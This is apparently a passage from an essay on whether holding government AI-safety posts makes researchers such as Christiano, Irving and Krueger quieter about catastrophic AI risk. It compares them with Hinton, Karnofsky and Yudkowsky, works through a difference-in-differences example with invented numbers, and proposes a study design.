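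Asking for a slowdown also became less eccentric between 2023 and 2026. Under Christiano's statement on joining the OpenAI board, one reader mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence. A former official who asked for a slowdown that autumn risked his reputation less than he would have in 2024. Even so, Constantin reported that Christiano stressed he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

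### People who never held a post

Alarm also rose among people who had no government post to leave, which is the main difficulty in interpreting these cases. Geoffrey Hinton, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long public records and could serve as a comparison group, though each has drawbacks.

Hinton used to put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe for humanity at about 10%. In December 2024 he told the BBC that the chance of human extinction within 30 years was 10% to 20%. According to Field, he said at the Toronto lectures in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control. His alarm seems to have grown over the same years as Christiano's. But he had left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely, which may explain some of the change.

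Karnofsky is a closer match for Christiano, because both were promoting responsible scaling policies in the autumn of 2023. In March of that year, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer* put him at 50% on what it called a somewhat related question. In *We're Not Ready*, also from 2023, he wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him, though he was less sure that a partial pause would be good. So a researcher who promoted similar policies but had no government job said he would like a pause, which Christiano did not quite say. In 2025, however, Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic, so since then he has also had an employer to consider when he speaks publicly.

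Yudkowsky has neither problem, but the same list put him above 90%. He could hardly become more pessimistic, so his later statements are weak evidence of how events changed people's minds.

The list also included figures of about 30% for the average person working in AI alignment, 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland and 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Christiano's figure was therefore below the average for his field a year before the government hired him, though newspapers called him a doomer.

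We can't directly compare Hinton's figures with Christiano's, because a 30-year risk of extinction and a three-year risk of losing control are different. The direction is still fairly clear, and it was the same inside the AI companies. In his September statement, Christiano cited a post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and said that many researchers and leaders in the industry doubted that rapid self-improvement by AI was compatible with safe development. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented Christiano's statement as part of a wave of warnings that week. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of several leading companies, none of whom had just left a government post, have also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to "deliberately pace" automated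 AI development.

### A worked example

Economists often deal with this sort of problem with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the people affected by something changed, then subtract the change over the same period among similar people it did not affect.

Suppose we count the public warnings about catastrophe that an average researcher gives each year. These numbers are invented.

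| | Before | In office | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointees | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Comparison group, same years | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Anyone who looked only at the appointees would conclude that the job cost four warnings a year, and that people came out of it twice as outspoken as they went in. The comparison group changes both conclusions. The estimated effect of the post is

effect = change among appointees − change among the comparison group.

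While the appointees are in office, the difference between the two groups' changes is (2 − 6) − (9 − 6) = −7. The appointees' warnings fell by four a year while everyone else's rose by three, so the post reduced their warnings by seven a year. After they leave, the difference is (12 − 6) − (15 − 6) = −3. They give twice as many warnings as they did before taking the post, but three fewer a year than if they had never taken it.

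In this example, the co-optation view would be partly right about people who look like counterexamples to it. The same could be true of Irving or Christiano, and their current alarming statements don't rule it out.

The calculation assumes that, without the job, the appointees would have followed the same path as the comparison group. That assumption is wrong if governments choose people who are slow to become alarmed. Suppose the appointees would have risen only from 6 to 7 without the job. The true effect of being in office is then 2 − 7 = −5, and the other two points come from selection. One way to test the assumption is to check whether the two groups moved together over several years before anyone took office.

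The comparison group may also react to the appointments. If Anna, the invented official, turns down interviews that a university colleague then accepts, the colleague's count goes up because of Anna's job, and the method exaggerates the effect on public debate. If other researchers tone down their warnings because they hope for the next post, the method understates the effect.

### Leavers, later jobs and private advice

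Officials decide when to leave, and those frustrated at having to keep quiet are probably more likely to go. The people who remain might sound milder than Irving or Krueger if they left too. This is less of a concern with Irving, because in *Reflections on AISI* he gave family reasons for leaving.

The work people take up after a government post also affects what they say. Krueger runs an organisation that exists to stop the race to superintelligence, so we should expect him to talk about it often. But he already doubted purely technical solutions while he was at Cambridge. In an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, he called advanced AI an unprecedented problem of global coordination, in which technical research was "unlikely to play a decisive" role. This is close to his later emphasis on international limits. His current job may have made him more outspoken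 without changing his views very much.

Christiano's position at OpenAI could make his public statements more moderate or more blunt. It seems to have softened his first statement, but the OpenAI Foundation praised him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, so it recruited him partly to speak with some bluntness.

Private advice is even harder to account for. When Leung left her full-time posts, the Cabinet Office credited her with helping to shape the government's approach to advanced AI, but it did not say what she had advised or whether ministers had ever rejected her advice. Governments also choose which advice to publish, as the prime minister's office did with UK AISI's letter to Burnham, so what they publish will tend to make officials seem to agree with ministers more than they do.

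Irving told Reed that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. UK AISI could present its own research to a foreign government alongside work by outside groups such as METR, and he thought governments were much more receptive to this than they would have been to the outside groups alone. If he is right, some warnings reached people who would have ignored a blog post, and a count of public statements would miss those warnings.

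### How to run a better test

A small research team could learn much more from public material. Eight appointees are too few, so the study would need to include less famous technical staff and people at similar bodies elsewhere, such as the European Union's AI Office. Thirty appointees might be realistic. The team would match each appointee with two researchers who never held a post but had published about as often, worked in the same field and expressed similar levels of worry. It should base the matching on statements from at least two years before the appointment, since candidates may have softened their language while hoping for a job.

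The team would then collect all the public statements the 90 people made over four years, including forum posts, interviews, talks and newspaper articles, and count them by month. It would have to count warnings separately from technical posts like Irving's.

Two people would score the wording of each statement without knowing who wrote it or when. Their copies would have to omit names, job titles, dates and the names of AI models, because a reference to GPT-4 reveals the year. A simple scale could run from no mention of catastrophe, through "serious risks", to a claim that mass death or loss of control is likely soon. They would separately record calls for a pause and whom the speaker wanted to act.

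If the 90 people average two relevant statements a month, there would be 8,640 to read. Two coders who each spent two minutes on every statement would need 576 hours in total, or about seven weeks of full-time work each.

The team should never count a missing numerical estimate as zero, and when two estimates are comparable, it should compare their odds instead of their percentages. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1. A move from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds, and so does a move from 2% to 4%, even though the first is a change of five percentage points and the second a change of two.

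Timing would help separate the explanations. Speech rules and a deliberate choice to speak out less in exchange for influence should both produce a sudden drop in outspokenness in the first month that lasts until the person leaves, unlike the habit of caution Thomson described, which develops more slowly. A drop caused by the rules should be larger in Britain than in the United States, whereas one caused by a deliberate choice should also appear among advisers and American officials.

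The team could test how easily chance could produce the same result by giving the comparison researchers random appointment dates and checking how often their warnings fell by as much after those dates. It could also compare people appointed in 2024 with people not appointed until 2026. Both groups eventually got posts, which removes some of the difference between people governments want and people they don't.

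Even this study would not show whether appointees held back out of fear or because they thought it wise. To find out, the team would have to ask former officials which invitations they turned down and whether anybody had told them to. In Britain it could also use freedom of information requests to learn how many times UK AISI staff had asked to speak publicly and how many times the institute had refused.
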